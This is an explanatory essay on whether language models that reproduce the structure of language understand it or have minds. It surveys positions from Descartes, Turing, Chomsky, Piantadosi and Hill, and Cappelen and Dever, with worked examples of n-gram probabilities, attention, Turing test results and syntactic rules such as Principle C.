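# Whether a language model that reproduces the structure of language understands it or has a mind

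## The question, and what a language model is

A language model is a neural network that learns, from very large amounts of text, to assign a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. Conversational systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that have had a good deal of further training. They write fluent, grammatical text on almost any subject, but linguists, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether these systems understand the language they produce and whether they have a mind or any part of one.

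In 1637, René Descartes wrote that he could imagine a machine that uttered words, but not one that arranged them into a sensible answer to whatever anyone said to it, which he thought even the dullest people could do. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, begins with his remark and reports that language models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Either machines have acquired what Descartes thought only a mind could supply, or his test was a poor way to detect a mind.

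### The argument from structure

Much of the disagreement concerns one short argument:

1. The model reproduces the structure of language.
2. Structure is what is essential to language.
3. Language is part of the mind.
4. So the model has captured something essential to mind.

"Structure" here means the patterns that govern how words combine, especially the nesting of phrases within phrases. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Speakers treat "the keys to the cabinet" as a unit with a smaller phrase inside it, and match the verb to its main noun, "keys".

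The rival explanation of step 1 is statistical mimicry. A system trained on trillions of words might produce suitable text from regularities in past text, without understanding any of it. Such a system is usually called a "stochastic parrot". The psychologist Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, calls that label an insult to the intelligence of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT every week. This reply is weak on its own, because people also confided in ELIZA, a 1966 program that worked by simple text substitution, and some even asked its maker to leave the room while they did. A better reply separates two readings of step 1. A model's output may have the structure of language, or something inside the model may represent that structure and use it to produce the output. People who favour the mimicry explanation accept only the claim about output.

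Four views differ on which steps of the argument hold. People who take mastery of language as evidence of understanding defend nearly all of it. Lupyan holds this view ("What counts is use!"), as do the linguists Futrell and Mahowald, who find it hard to maintain that the leading models do not understand language at all (*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, 2026).

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition accept steps 2 and 3 but reject step 1. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that human language is a computational system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought. On this account, a model that analyses "flattened" strings of words has not reproduced such a system, however good the strings look. Chomsky had already argued in 1957 that statistics could not distinguish grammatical sentences from merely frequent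 ones.

Critics who say that models produce form without meaning can accept step 1 and reject step 2. They argue that what matters in language is that words are about things and that speakers mean something by them. The best-known example of structure without meaning is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who cannot read Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for the symbols.

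The remaining people dispute step 3 because they think a system can have language without thought or a mind. Some distinguish formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use the language in the world. Others define language as something that exists outside people's heads, as Borchmann (2025) does in *Language Models Model Language*.

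Rejecting a step stops the argument without refuting its conclusion. A model could still have something of a mind for reasons unconnected with grammar.

### What "part of the mind" can mean

The claim in step 3 that "language is part of the mind" can mean at least three things, and the strength of the argument depends on which one the speaker intends.

It can mean that language is a capacity realised in people's heads. Chomsky calls the internal state of a speaker's language faculty I-language. Ladyman and Nefdt explain in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that linguists of this school take sentences to be psychological structures, and that sounds or marks on paper give only indirect access to them. On this reading, step 3 is close to a truism, but step 1 is much harder to establish, because a model trains on the marks and would have to have recovered the capacity that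 produced them.

It can also mean that language is the medium of thought. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975 that much of cognition uses inner representations with their own grammar. This language of thought hypothesis would explain why anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. The argument would be strongest on this reading, because whatever captured the structure of language would also have captured the structure of thinking. But it requires two large assumptions, that the hypothesis is true and that the inner language is enough like English or Polish to be inferred from text.

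Alternatively, language is a public system that minds use, as they use money or a calendar. Borchmann takes a pure form of this position from the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. On this definition, text is language itself, so step 1 is easy to defend. Step 3 is then hardly true, but Borchmann accepts this. Whether a model that correctly uses "justice" understands the word as a human does is irrelevant to him, just as nobody asks whether a calculator understands "1+2" before relying on it.

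The problem with the argument is that it relies on two senses of "language". Its evidence is that models reproduce the public system, but its plausibility comes from the capacity, which almost certainly belongs to the mind. To connect the two, a defender has to show that nothing could reproduce the public system so well without having something like the capacity.

Even if the defender succeeds, having one part of a mind need not amount to having a mind. "Essential" in step 4 means at most that minds like ours could not do without the thing, and a pump that moves blood does something essential to an animal without being an animal. Human minds also perceive, remember, want and feel. If language is the medium of thought, having language would also bring a good deal of reasoning, but it might bring no other part of a mind if language is a separate capacity or a public tool.

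### Describing language, having it, understanding it, having a mind

People also confuse four claims about the models: that a model describes language well, that it has language, that it understands language, and that it has a mind. Evidence for one is often only weak evidence for the next.

Describing language requires less than understanding it, because a model can describe language well without having any itself. Ladyman and Nefdt point out that the best geocentric astronomy predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures, even though it put the Earth in the wrong place. They conclude that language models are good scientific models of the text they train on, and capture something of language itself, but that this doesn't make them accurate models of human cognition.

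A system could also understand language without processing it as humans do. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, imagines two aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written within a year and become phenomenal conversationalists. Most people would probably say that the aliens have language and understand it. Yet there would be no reason to expect the machinery in their heads to work like ours, so they would be poor models of how humans process language. Resnik uses the example to oppose what he calls the "argument from amazingness", the inference from human-like performance to human-like machinery. His objection is a good one against treating language models as models of the human mind, but it leaves open whether they understand language. If anything, the aliens make it easier to imagine a kind of understanding unlike ours.

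Lupyan counts proficient use of language as having language, and notes that his five-year-old speaks very competently but cannot diagram a sentence. Whether proficient use is also understanding depends on what understanding requires. Some philosophers think it requires a connection between words and things, while others think it requires the right pattern of inferences. Having a mind involves more, including beliefs, intentions and perhaps experience. Whether models understand language is also a separate question from how well they explain human language. Futrell and Mahowald think that the leading models understand language to some extent, but that linguistic theory still explains human language better than the models do.

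### How a language model predicts

The unit that a model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of a word. English tokens mostly match words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, show the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy splitting into 27 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a conditional probability for every token in its vocabulary:

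P(next token | all the tokens before it)

The bar means "given". The simplest kind of language model, the bigram model, looks back only one word and gets its probabilities by counting, so one can work it by hand. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, use a corpus of three sentences:

- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

The word "I" occurs three times, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so P(am | I) = 2/3 and P(do | I) = 1/3. "Am" occurs twice, once before "Sam" and once at the end of a sentence, so P(Sam | am) = 1/2, and the probability of stopping after "am" is also 1/2. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the probability of starting with "I" is 2/3.

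The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of each word and of stopping after the last one. For "I am Sam" this is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9, where the last factor is the probability of stopping after "Sam". For "I am" as a complete sentence it is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/9. The model therefore gives "I am" twice the probability of "I am Sam", even though only "I am Sam" appears as a complete sentence in the corpus. So even this toy model does more than store and replay its text, though no one would say it understands language.

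Counting fails when we use more of the preceding words to predict the next one, because people invent new sentences all the time and even the whole web is too small to give good counts for them. A table of counts also doesn't record which words are alike. Borchmann remarks that for a model of this type, "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" are not similar.

Large language models replace the table with a neural network that has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and training places tokens with similar uses near one another. In Jurafsky and Martin's illustration, the network is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network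 again, building even long answers one token at a time. After "all", the probability of "the" is .77, so the chance of getting "all the" is .44 × .77, or about .34.

A mechanism called attention lets the network use distant words. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, explain it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", and its twin that ends "too wide". "It" is the chicken in one and the road in the other, so one fixed vector for "it" will not do. At each layer of the network, attention rebuilds a token's vector as a weighted mix of the vectors up to that point. In simplified form:

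aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summing over every position j up to i

Here xⱼ is the vector of the token at position j, aᵢ is the new vector for the token at position i, and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. The weight αᵢⱼ is large when xᵢ and xⱼ match well, which the network scores by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. In a real transformer, the dominant design, the network first multiplies each vector by matrices adjusted in training, so that it can learn what counts as a match. When the network reaches "it", both "chicken" and "road" get high weights, which makes sense because the deciding word comes later. Each layer runs several of these mechanisms in parallel, and a model has from 12 to 96 layers or more.

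### Training, and what comes after text prediction

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the network over text from the web, books and other sources. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, and its parameters are adjusted to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Predicting the next token well can be demanding. Continuing "The square root of 4 is" correctly requires either some arithmetic or training on enough similar sentences, and the dispute about mimicry begins with the question of which one explains the model's answer.

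Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does little else reliably. When a user told an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. Developers address this in post-training. In instruction tuning, they train the model on many instructions paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, people or other models pick the better of two responses, and developers make the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. To train reasoning, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or logic, and reward it for correct answers. Many systems also work as agents. Some of the tokens they generate are commands that run a search engine, a calculator or another program, and the results come back as further text.

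Present systems are trained to do much more than predict text. They still produce one token at a time, but after post-training their probabilities reflect what raters preferred and which answers were correct, as well as what would be likely to come next on the web. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model can only predict tokens because developers pretrained it to predict tokens. They argue that this inference fails even for a base model, because the objective that shaped a system doesn't completely describe what the system does. Futrell and Mahowald make a parallel point about learning from strings of words, noting that humans learn language from sound and nobody concludes that they can represent only sound. These points rebut one argument against understanding, but they don't show that models understand. A network might have learned grammar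 and arithmetic, or a large number of shallow cues, and one has to examine it to find out.

### Competence and performance

Examining a language model is difficult because what a system does on a given occasion (its performance) is an imperfect guide to what it knows or can do (its competence). Chomsky drew this distinction. For example, a speaker's grammar may allow clauses to be nested inside clauses without limit, but nobody can produce such a sentence past a few levels. Linguists attribute this to limits on memory rather than to the grammar.

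The same caution applies to models' test scores. A model can score well without the ability being tested, because the test questions may have been in its training text or a superficial cue may happen to go with the right answers. It can also score badly for reasons unrelated to that ability. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, cite a figure of 85% for how often people produce the right verb form in test sentences of the "keys to the cabinet" type, and nobody infers from the errors that English speakers do not know how verbs agree.

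Raw probabilities are also an unreliable guide to what a model has learned about grammar. GPT-2, an early model, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as likely because the grammatical one uses rarer words. A fairer test keeps the context the same and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

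Post-training can also change a model's performance while leaving most of its underlying knowledge unchanged. In preliminary tests, Lupyan found that base models struggle to produce ungrammatical or truly meaningless sentences. Models seem to gain this ability to separate grammar from meaning after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions that contains no judgements about grammar. A model is very unlikely to have learned English from so few examples, so the fine-tuning probably enabled it to use what it had already learned in pretraining. If so, an assessment of a model's competence may depend on which version was tested.

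## The view that mastering language is evidence of understanding

The idea that conversation can reveal a mind long predates the computer. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi presents Descartes's remark about talking machines as a test for other minds. Anyone can observe that other people reply sensibly to whatever comes up, even though nobody can observe their thoughts. Chomsky, quoted in the title of *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023), says Descartes attributed minds to other people because he could imagine no mechanism that would use language so inventively.

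In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to pass as the human. If interrogators cannot tell which is which, Turing argued, they have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine unintelligent. His argument relies only on consistency, because whoever accepts conversation as evidence of intelligence in a person should accept it in a machine too. Unlike Descartes's inference, it does not depend on machines being unable to converse.

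### What happened when people ran the test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Interrogators used a split screen to write to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They analysed 1,023 games and released their first results in 2025. Every language model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human, and was given some recent news and details of the study. In some games, the model was also told to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen later ran a separate study with 15-minute conversations.

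The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
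| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was chosen over the real person in 73% of its games overall. The other passes are a little less secure, because a model passes if interrogators do no better than chance, and a small study can miss a real difference. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check for this, and interrogators reliably picked it out. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a smaller Finnish test that also ended near chance, with 17 correct final verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided in 36 games. The researchers had expected Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder.

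It is less clear what the scores measure. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, but interrogators chose them as the human about equally often. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited linguistic style as a reason for their choice. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now tests humanlikeness more than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so, since they did much better once they were told.

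Jones and Bergen argue that tricks of style cannot explain the whole result, because a machine has to seem more human than the person it is competing against. That seems right for scores near 50%. But GPT-4.5's score of 73% is hard to read as a measure of command of English, since the people it beat presumably had full command of it. The tests are good evidence that models can carry on a short conversation. They mainly answer the old objection that no machine could do this. Supporters of the view still have to explain why doing it should involve understanding.

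### The creative aspect of language use

Chomsky called the ability that impressed Descartes the "creative aspect of language use". Carchidi describes it as the stimulus-free, unbounded, yet appropriate use of language. Someone caught in the rain might complain, recite a poem or ask when the next bus comes. The rain does not determine which of these they do, and their sentence may be one that nobody has said before, yet it will usually suit the occasion.

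Linguists in Chomsky's tradition made the problem manageable by splitting it. They used the theory of computation to describe the system that makes new sentences possible, and set aside the question of how speakers choose what to say. Chomsky wrote that we are as far from answering that question as Descartes was, and he thought the answer would probably always remain beyond science.

Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis (2026) disagree in *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings of the creative aspect of language use*, a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article. They argue that language models are the first viable scientific models of this ability, and they propose four mechanisms behind it:

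- Models encode millions of features, which lets them register very fine differences in meaning and context.
- Attention amplifies the details of a conversation that bear on what to say next.
- Generating one token at a time turns the choice of a whole reply into a series of manageable choices, and allows sentences that nobody has written before.
- Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs over others, fits what the model writes to the situation and the user's goals.

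On this account, earlier dialogue systems failed because their designers built them for narrow domains and gave them far too few features. Sripada and his co-authors concede that language models often have trouble with irony, indirect requests and conversational hints, and that the most capable ones learn from internet-scale text, but they regard these limitations as research problems within the new approach.

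Their case is good for novelty and appropriateness but weaker for freedom from stimuli. A model computes its probabilities from the text it is given, and it writes only when a person or a program runs it. Picking tokens at random makes the output vary, but random variation is not choice. Sripada and his co-authors require only behaviour that goes beyond fixed associations between stimulus and response, and models plausibly meet that standard. Carchidi says that Chomsky's tradition uses the notion to mark out a form of intellectual freedom specific to humans. If that freedom means that nothing in a speaker or her surroundings determines what she will say, then no mechanism could have it, and science could not explain it in people or in models.

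If the mechanistic account is right, Descartes's reason for treating conversation as a sign of mind no longer holds, because he assumed that no mechanism could produce it. Anyone who still wants to infer understanding from conversation needs another reason to connect the two. Many researchers think there is one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

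### Judging by use

Lupyan counts proficient use of a language as having it. He is replying to linguists who asked models to draw the syntactic tree of a sentence with nested clauses, and who took the models' failures as a sign that they lacked basic principles of linguistic structure. Lupyan thinks a model that passes the Turing test without conforming to a theory of syntax is evidence against the theory. For Lupyan, what matters is what people do with language, such as working out what others think from what they say, sharing their goals so they can cooperate, and persuading each other.

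He borrows a comparison from a Terry Bisson short story in which bears have learned to make fire and keep it going all winter. People could insist that the bears' fire is not real fire, or they could wonder whether they had been wrong about bears or about what it takes to control fire.

The comparison with fire works against people who decide in advance what a machine can do. But whatever burns and gives heat is a fire, no matter who lit it, while producing the right words may not be enough for understanding. A student who has memorised a proof can write the same lines as one who understands it, so a teacher who wants to tell them apart will change the problem. Lupyan could reply that handling the changed problem is also use, and that models often manage it. He would be right that varied use is much better evidence of understanding than a single performance.

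Lupyan's list of what people do with language is also ambiguous. "Making one's goals known" can describe an effect, that readers form an idea of what will happen next, or an action by something that has goals. A sceptic can accept that models produce the effect, but saying that they perform the action assumes part of what is in dispute. Lupyan's argument therefore supports the claim that models have language better than the claim that they understand it. Futrell and Mahowald agree with him that the systems have learned to use language, and they allow for the possibility of an understanding that differs from the human kind and may change as methods do.

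### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that understanding inside a model would consist largely of relations between concepts. They reject the objection that a model trained on text cannot acquire meanings because it has no access to the things words refer to. They point out that many meaningful expressions refer to nothing. "Perpetual motion machine" is one, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it, although presumably nobody has made one.

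Their main example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of gummed paper, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these cases, so their knowledge of it cannot be a list of the things it refers to. They know, roughly, that one pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter so that someone will deliver it.

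On this view, the meaning of "stamp" is its position in a network that includes "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Philosophers call this position its conceptual role, and they call the theory that meaning arises from such roles conceptual role semantics. The network lets one infer from a missing stamp that the sender may not have paid and that the letter may not arrive. When one part of the network changes, the rest changes with it. After credit cards became a form of payment, for example, nobody had to learn separately that one could buy stamps with them.

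A language model can pick up at least some of this. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has important pieces of the role once it assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered. The vectors described earlier give a simple picture of how a network might store such relations. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay for general readers, places animals on a graph with lethality on one axis and speed on the other, with a rattlesnake at (8, 3), a tiger at (10, 10) and a scorpion at (5, 2). The rattlesnake is closer to the scorpion, at a distance of √(3² + 1²) or about 3.2, than to the tiger, at √(2² + 7²) or about 7.3. A real model develops thousands of dimensions in training, and most have no neat label, but Piantadosi and Hill cite work that found scales in word vectors running from "small" to "big" and from "safe" to "dangerous".

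It may seem surprising that text should contain enough information for this. Piantadosi and Hill's explanation is that people's concepts produced the text, so a learner can work backwards from the text to the concepts, much as astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also mention a result from 1980 by Packard and colleagues, who showed that one can sometimes recover the geometry of a system with several dimensions from a record of only one. A swinging pendulum makes a simple case. Two numbers give its state, its position and its speed. Suppose someone records only the position x, and plots each reading against the one taken a fixed time τ earlier:

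(x(t), x(t − τ))

With a suitable delay, the points form a closed loop, as they would if position had been plotted against speed. The record of position therefore contained information about speed. Text is much messier, and no theorem guarantees that concepts can be recovered from it. Piantadosi and Hill use the result as an analogy to show that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner can extract from limited data.

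If meaning lies in the relations between internal states, as their theory holds, then direct evidence of it has to come from inside the network. Success at tasks that depend on relations between concepts is indirect evidence, but fluent output alone is not enough to establish meaning. Nor can anyone rule meaning out by pointing to a model's training data or objective.

Similar vectors are also not enough for a conceptual role. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that the theory has traditionally required sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same sentences and may end up close together, but anyone who understands them knows that soup cannot be both at once. The word "and" makes the requirement precise. Its role consists of two rules:

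- from A and from B, infer "A and B"
- from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" is meaningless when a model produces it, although "and" refers to no object and so ought to be the easiest word for a model to mean something by. On the usual definition, the role that matters for a word's meaning is its role in an individual's reasoning or in guiding her actions. The dispute is therefore about whether the model reasons with "and" or only produces text that looks like the result of reasoning. This can be investigated, for example by checking whether one mechanism in the network applies the rules for "A and B" whatever A and B are about.

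Millière and Buckner list further difficulties, some of which affect the theory even when it is applied to people. The philosopher Ned Block, who helped develop it, questioned whether a concept's role is its content or only helps to determine it. The difference matters because a network of relations can fit more than one subject. For example, the small network around "stamp" also fits a train ticket, which someone buys and gives to a passenger so that the railway will carry the passenger. Further links distinguish the two, since letters have envelopes and passengers do not. Piantadosi and Hill think that the right relations allow one to work out what a word refers to. Block doubted that relations among concepts could ever do this without some connection to the world outside the network, and so doubted that they could determine what would make "The stamp is on the letter" true.

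Another difficulty is holism. If a word's meaning is its place in the whole network, then a change to any part of the network seems to change every meaning, and no two people mean the same thing by "stamp". A natural reply is that communication requires similar roles, not identical ones. Piantadosi and Hill's discussion of water suggests the same answer. The concept of water already had a role before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so the discovery added to the word's meaning rather than creating it. If meaning comes in degrees like this, a model could share much of it without sharing all of it, though defenders of this reply would then have to say how much similarity is enough.

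The lack of perception and action is a more serious problem for language models. Block's own version of the theory required roles to connect sensory input with behaviour. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even theories that identify meaning with inference need something to link seeing a cat with saying "This is a cat", and saying it with what one does next. Piantadosi and Hill accept that experience of perceiving and acting would probably give a machine the most humanlike understanding. But they treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role that matters for only some concepts, and they see no reason to think that a system with a single kind of input has no meanings at all.

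Nonzero replies that the systems have changed. A user can point a phone at an apple and ask what it is, and the model will name it and suggest desserts. Systems that also run programs affect things outside the conversation. So text is no longer the only input to many current systems. It is still unclear whether pictures and commands play the part in their concepts that seeing and handling apples plays in ours.

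### From answering a question to having beliefs

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from what models do in conversation and say almost nothing about how they do it. Their conclusion is the boldest in this debate. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, which can know, believe and want things. Their argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise, goes roughly like this:

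1. People have a reliable everyday practice of recognising acts such as answering a question.
2. When they apply this practice to a language model as they would to a person, they find that it answers questions, and they mean this literally.
3. So there is an initial justification for believing that it does answer them.
4. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Nothing counts as answering unless it has some grasp of the question and means to reply to it.
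5. So whatever justifies the belief that the model answers also justifies the belief that it has these mental states.

Step 4 rests on what they call cognitive holism, the idea that mental states and acts form a connected network and cannot be ascribed one at a time. If the argument works, it shows without any premise about grammar that models have minds. Someone could therefore accept it and reject the argument from structure altogether.

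One objection is that step 2 is anthropomorphism. People developed the practice by dealing with each other, and it may be reliable only there. They also say that a calculator "thinks" the answer is 12 or that a car "doesn't want" to start. A fictionalist holds that talk of a model's beliefs is a pretence of this kind, which makes conversation easier without committing anyone to the beliefs being real. Cappelen and Dever reply that traditional theories of meaning and mind are themselves anthropomorphic, because they were modelled on human beings. They argue that the theories need to be freed of this bias before anyone uses them to exclude a machine.

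That reply is fair against a theory that requires a human body or childhood without saying why, but it does less to show that the everyday practice is reliable for machines. ELIZA's users also felt that something was answering them, and they were wrong. If Cappelen and Dever respond that the justification in step 3 is only initial, and that learning how ELIZA worked overturned it, then learning how language models work could overturn it for them too. The argument would then depend after all on what researchers find inside the models.

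"Answer" also has a weak sense. A page of frequently asked questions answers questions, and nobody supposes that it has intentions. If step 2 uses the weak sense, it is true, but step 4 no longer follows. If it uses the strong sense, ordinary observation can't establish that step 2 is true. Because holism ties acts and mental states together, the argument can also be reversed, so that a person who is more confident that models have no intentions than that they answer questions can conclude that they do not really answer. Which conclusion to draw depends on what else one believes about models, so confidence based on observing them answer can't decide the matter.

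Interpretationism gives a defender a firmer argument. It holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Most people predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its king, because following its calculations would take far too long. They do not need to suppose that a thermostat believes the room is cold, since its wiring explains its behaviour just as briefly. Cappelen and Dever begin with a single recognised act and extend the justification to the mental states behind it. An interpretationist instead asks whether beliefs and intentions make sense of the system's whole pattern of behaviour, including how it handles follow-up questions and corrects misreadings.

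The philosopher Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald came to this position from a more modest one. They first held that a model is a cultural technology whose words have meaning because it takes them from human writers, so it needs no intentions of its own. But models also appear to coin names for new things, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with keyboard characters. No earlier writer used those names for those parts, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. Lederman and Mahowald propose that if ascribing beliefs and intentions to a model is the most tractable way to explain what it does, then it has them, including the intention to name something.

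The word "tractable" makes the view depend on what researchers know. If they could explain a model's replies more simply in terms of its circuits, the case for ascribing beliefs to it would weaken, even though the model had not changed. Ascribing a belief also explains little if the supposed belief changes whenever someone rewords the question. Finally, an interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would have to say that a machine that looked up every reply in a gigantic table had the same beliefs as a person who said the same things. To avoid this, the interpretationist would have to add a condition about what goes on inside the machine.

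## The view that language is a faculty of the mind which models lack

Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that language is an internal system of the human mind, and that speech and text are only its outward products. In *Even deeper problems with neural network models of language*, Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) argue that the mind and brain create language almost completely, whereas vision largely organises a physical world that exists independently of the viewer. They conclude that the study of language has to start with the knowledge inside speakers.

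These linguists call the system the language faculty. In Chomsky's recent theory, its basic operation is Merge, which combines two elements into one unordered unit. Merging "the" and "boy" gives {the, boy}, and merging that with "saw" gives {saw, {the, boy}}. Merge is recursive, meaning it can apply to its own output, so a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of nested structures. Bolhuis and colleagues describe these as structures of thought, which a speaker may or may not put into words, and hold that they determine meaning.

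On this account, a system trained on text at best models what the language faculty produces, and it lacks the faculty itself. These linguists use "language" to mean that faculty, so in their view the model has captured neither language nor the part of the mind it belongs to.

### How structure fixes meaning

The view gets much of its force from sentences whose meaning depends on more than the order of the words. Coopmans and Martin, in *Diverging views on the role of structured representations*, discuss these three:

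- The boy was happy when he finished his essay.
- He was happy when the boy finished his essay.
- When he finished his essay, the boy was happy.

In the first sentence "he" can be the boy, but in the second "he" has to be someone else. A rule that a pronoun cannot come before the noun it stands for would fit these two sentences but not the third, where "he" comes first and can still be the boy.

Linguists explain the pattern with a relation called c-command. One expression c-commands another if the smallest branching phrase that contains the first also contains the second. Under a rule called Principle C, an expression like "the boy" cannot refer to the same person as an expression that c-commands it. In "He was happy when the boy finished his essay", the smallest branching phrase that contains "he" is the whole sentence, which includes "the boy", so the two must refer to different people.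 In the third sentence, the smallest branching phrase that contains "he" is the clause "he finished his essay", which does not include "the boy", so the two can refer to the same person. Children follow this rule from about the age of three.

Coopmans and Martin suspect that predicting the next word is a poor way to learn Principle C. The three example sentences are all good English and differ only in what they can mean. When Coopmans and Martin asked GPT-4o about the second sentence in November 2024, it first gave the right reading but then said that "he" could refer to the boy in a suitable context.

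A learner that only recorded which sentences occur could not discover the rule. But a language model predicts whole passages, and later sentences often show who "he" was. A model that had correctly identified him would predict those sentences better. Whether the improvement is large enough for training to produce the rule is an empirical question, and one conversation with a 2024 model does little to answer it.

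### "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously"

Chomsky's case against statistics goes back to his 1957 book *Syntactic Structures*, in which he compared two strings of words:

1. Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
2. Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise that only the first is grammatical. In the passage that Futrell and Mahowald quote, Chomsky assumes that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He infers that any statistical model would rule out both as equally "remote" from English, and that being grammatical therefore cannot be the same as being statistically likely.

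The argument works against the bigram model, which counts only pairs of words. If "green" has never followed "colorless", then P(green | colorless) = 0. Each string contains at least one unseen pair, so its probability is zero.

But Chomsky was wrong to say "any statistical model". Suppose that a model sorts words into classes such as nouns and verbs, and counts how often one class follows another. It can then calculate:

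P(word | previous word) = P(its class | previous class) × P(word | its class)

Both strings contain the same five words, so the last factors multiply to the same number in each. The strings differ only in the order of the classes, which is adjective, adjective, noun, verb, adverb in the first and the reverse in the second. In English, an adjective comes just before a noun far more often than just after one. Differences like this can make the first string much more probable, even if no two of its words have ever appeared together.

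Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, cites several studies since 2000 in which statistical models did tell the strings apart. In early 2023 he asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like Chomsky's. It began with "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly" and kept to the same grammatical pattern, although some of the other sentences made too much sense to be good matches.

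Part of Chomsky's point still holds, since a string can be fairly probable without being grammatical, as GPT-2's preference for "Snails died the old" showed. Futrell and Mahowald say that even an ideal statistical model would produce such cases, because length and plausibility also affect a sentence's probability. A model could still have learned the grammar, as one of several things that affect its probabilities.

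### Why these languages and no others

Chomsky also wanted linguistics to explain why human languages are as they are. He said a theory of grammar has explanatory adequacy if it allows all the languages that people could have and no others. He set this standard because of the problem a child faces in learning a language.

A child may notice that "The accordion is out in the rain" goes with the question "Is the accordion out in the rain?" At least two rules fit this pair. The child could move the first "is" to the front, or move the main clause's "is". The rules give different results for "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the accordion that being repaired is out in the rain?", while moving the main clause's "is" produces the correct question, "Is the accordion that is being repaired out in the rain?"

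Chomsky's explanation is that children never consider the first rule, because their language faculty allows only rules that refer to structure. The same restriction would explain why languages don't seem to have rules that depend on a word's numerical position.

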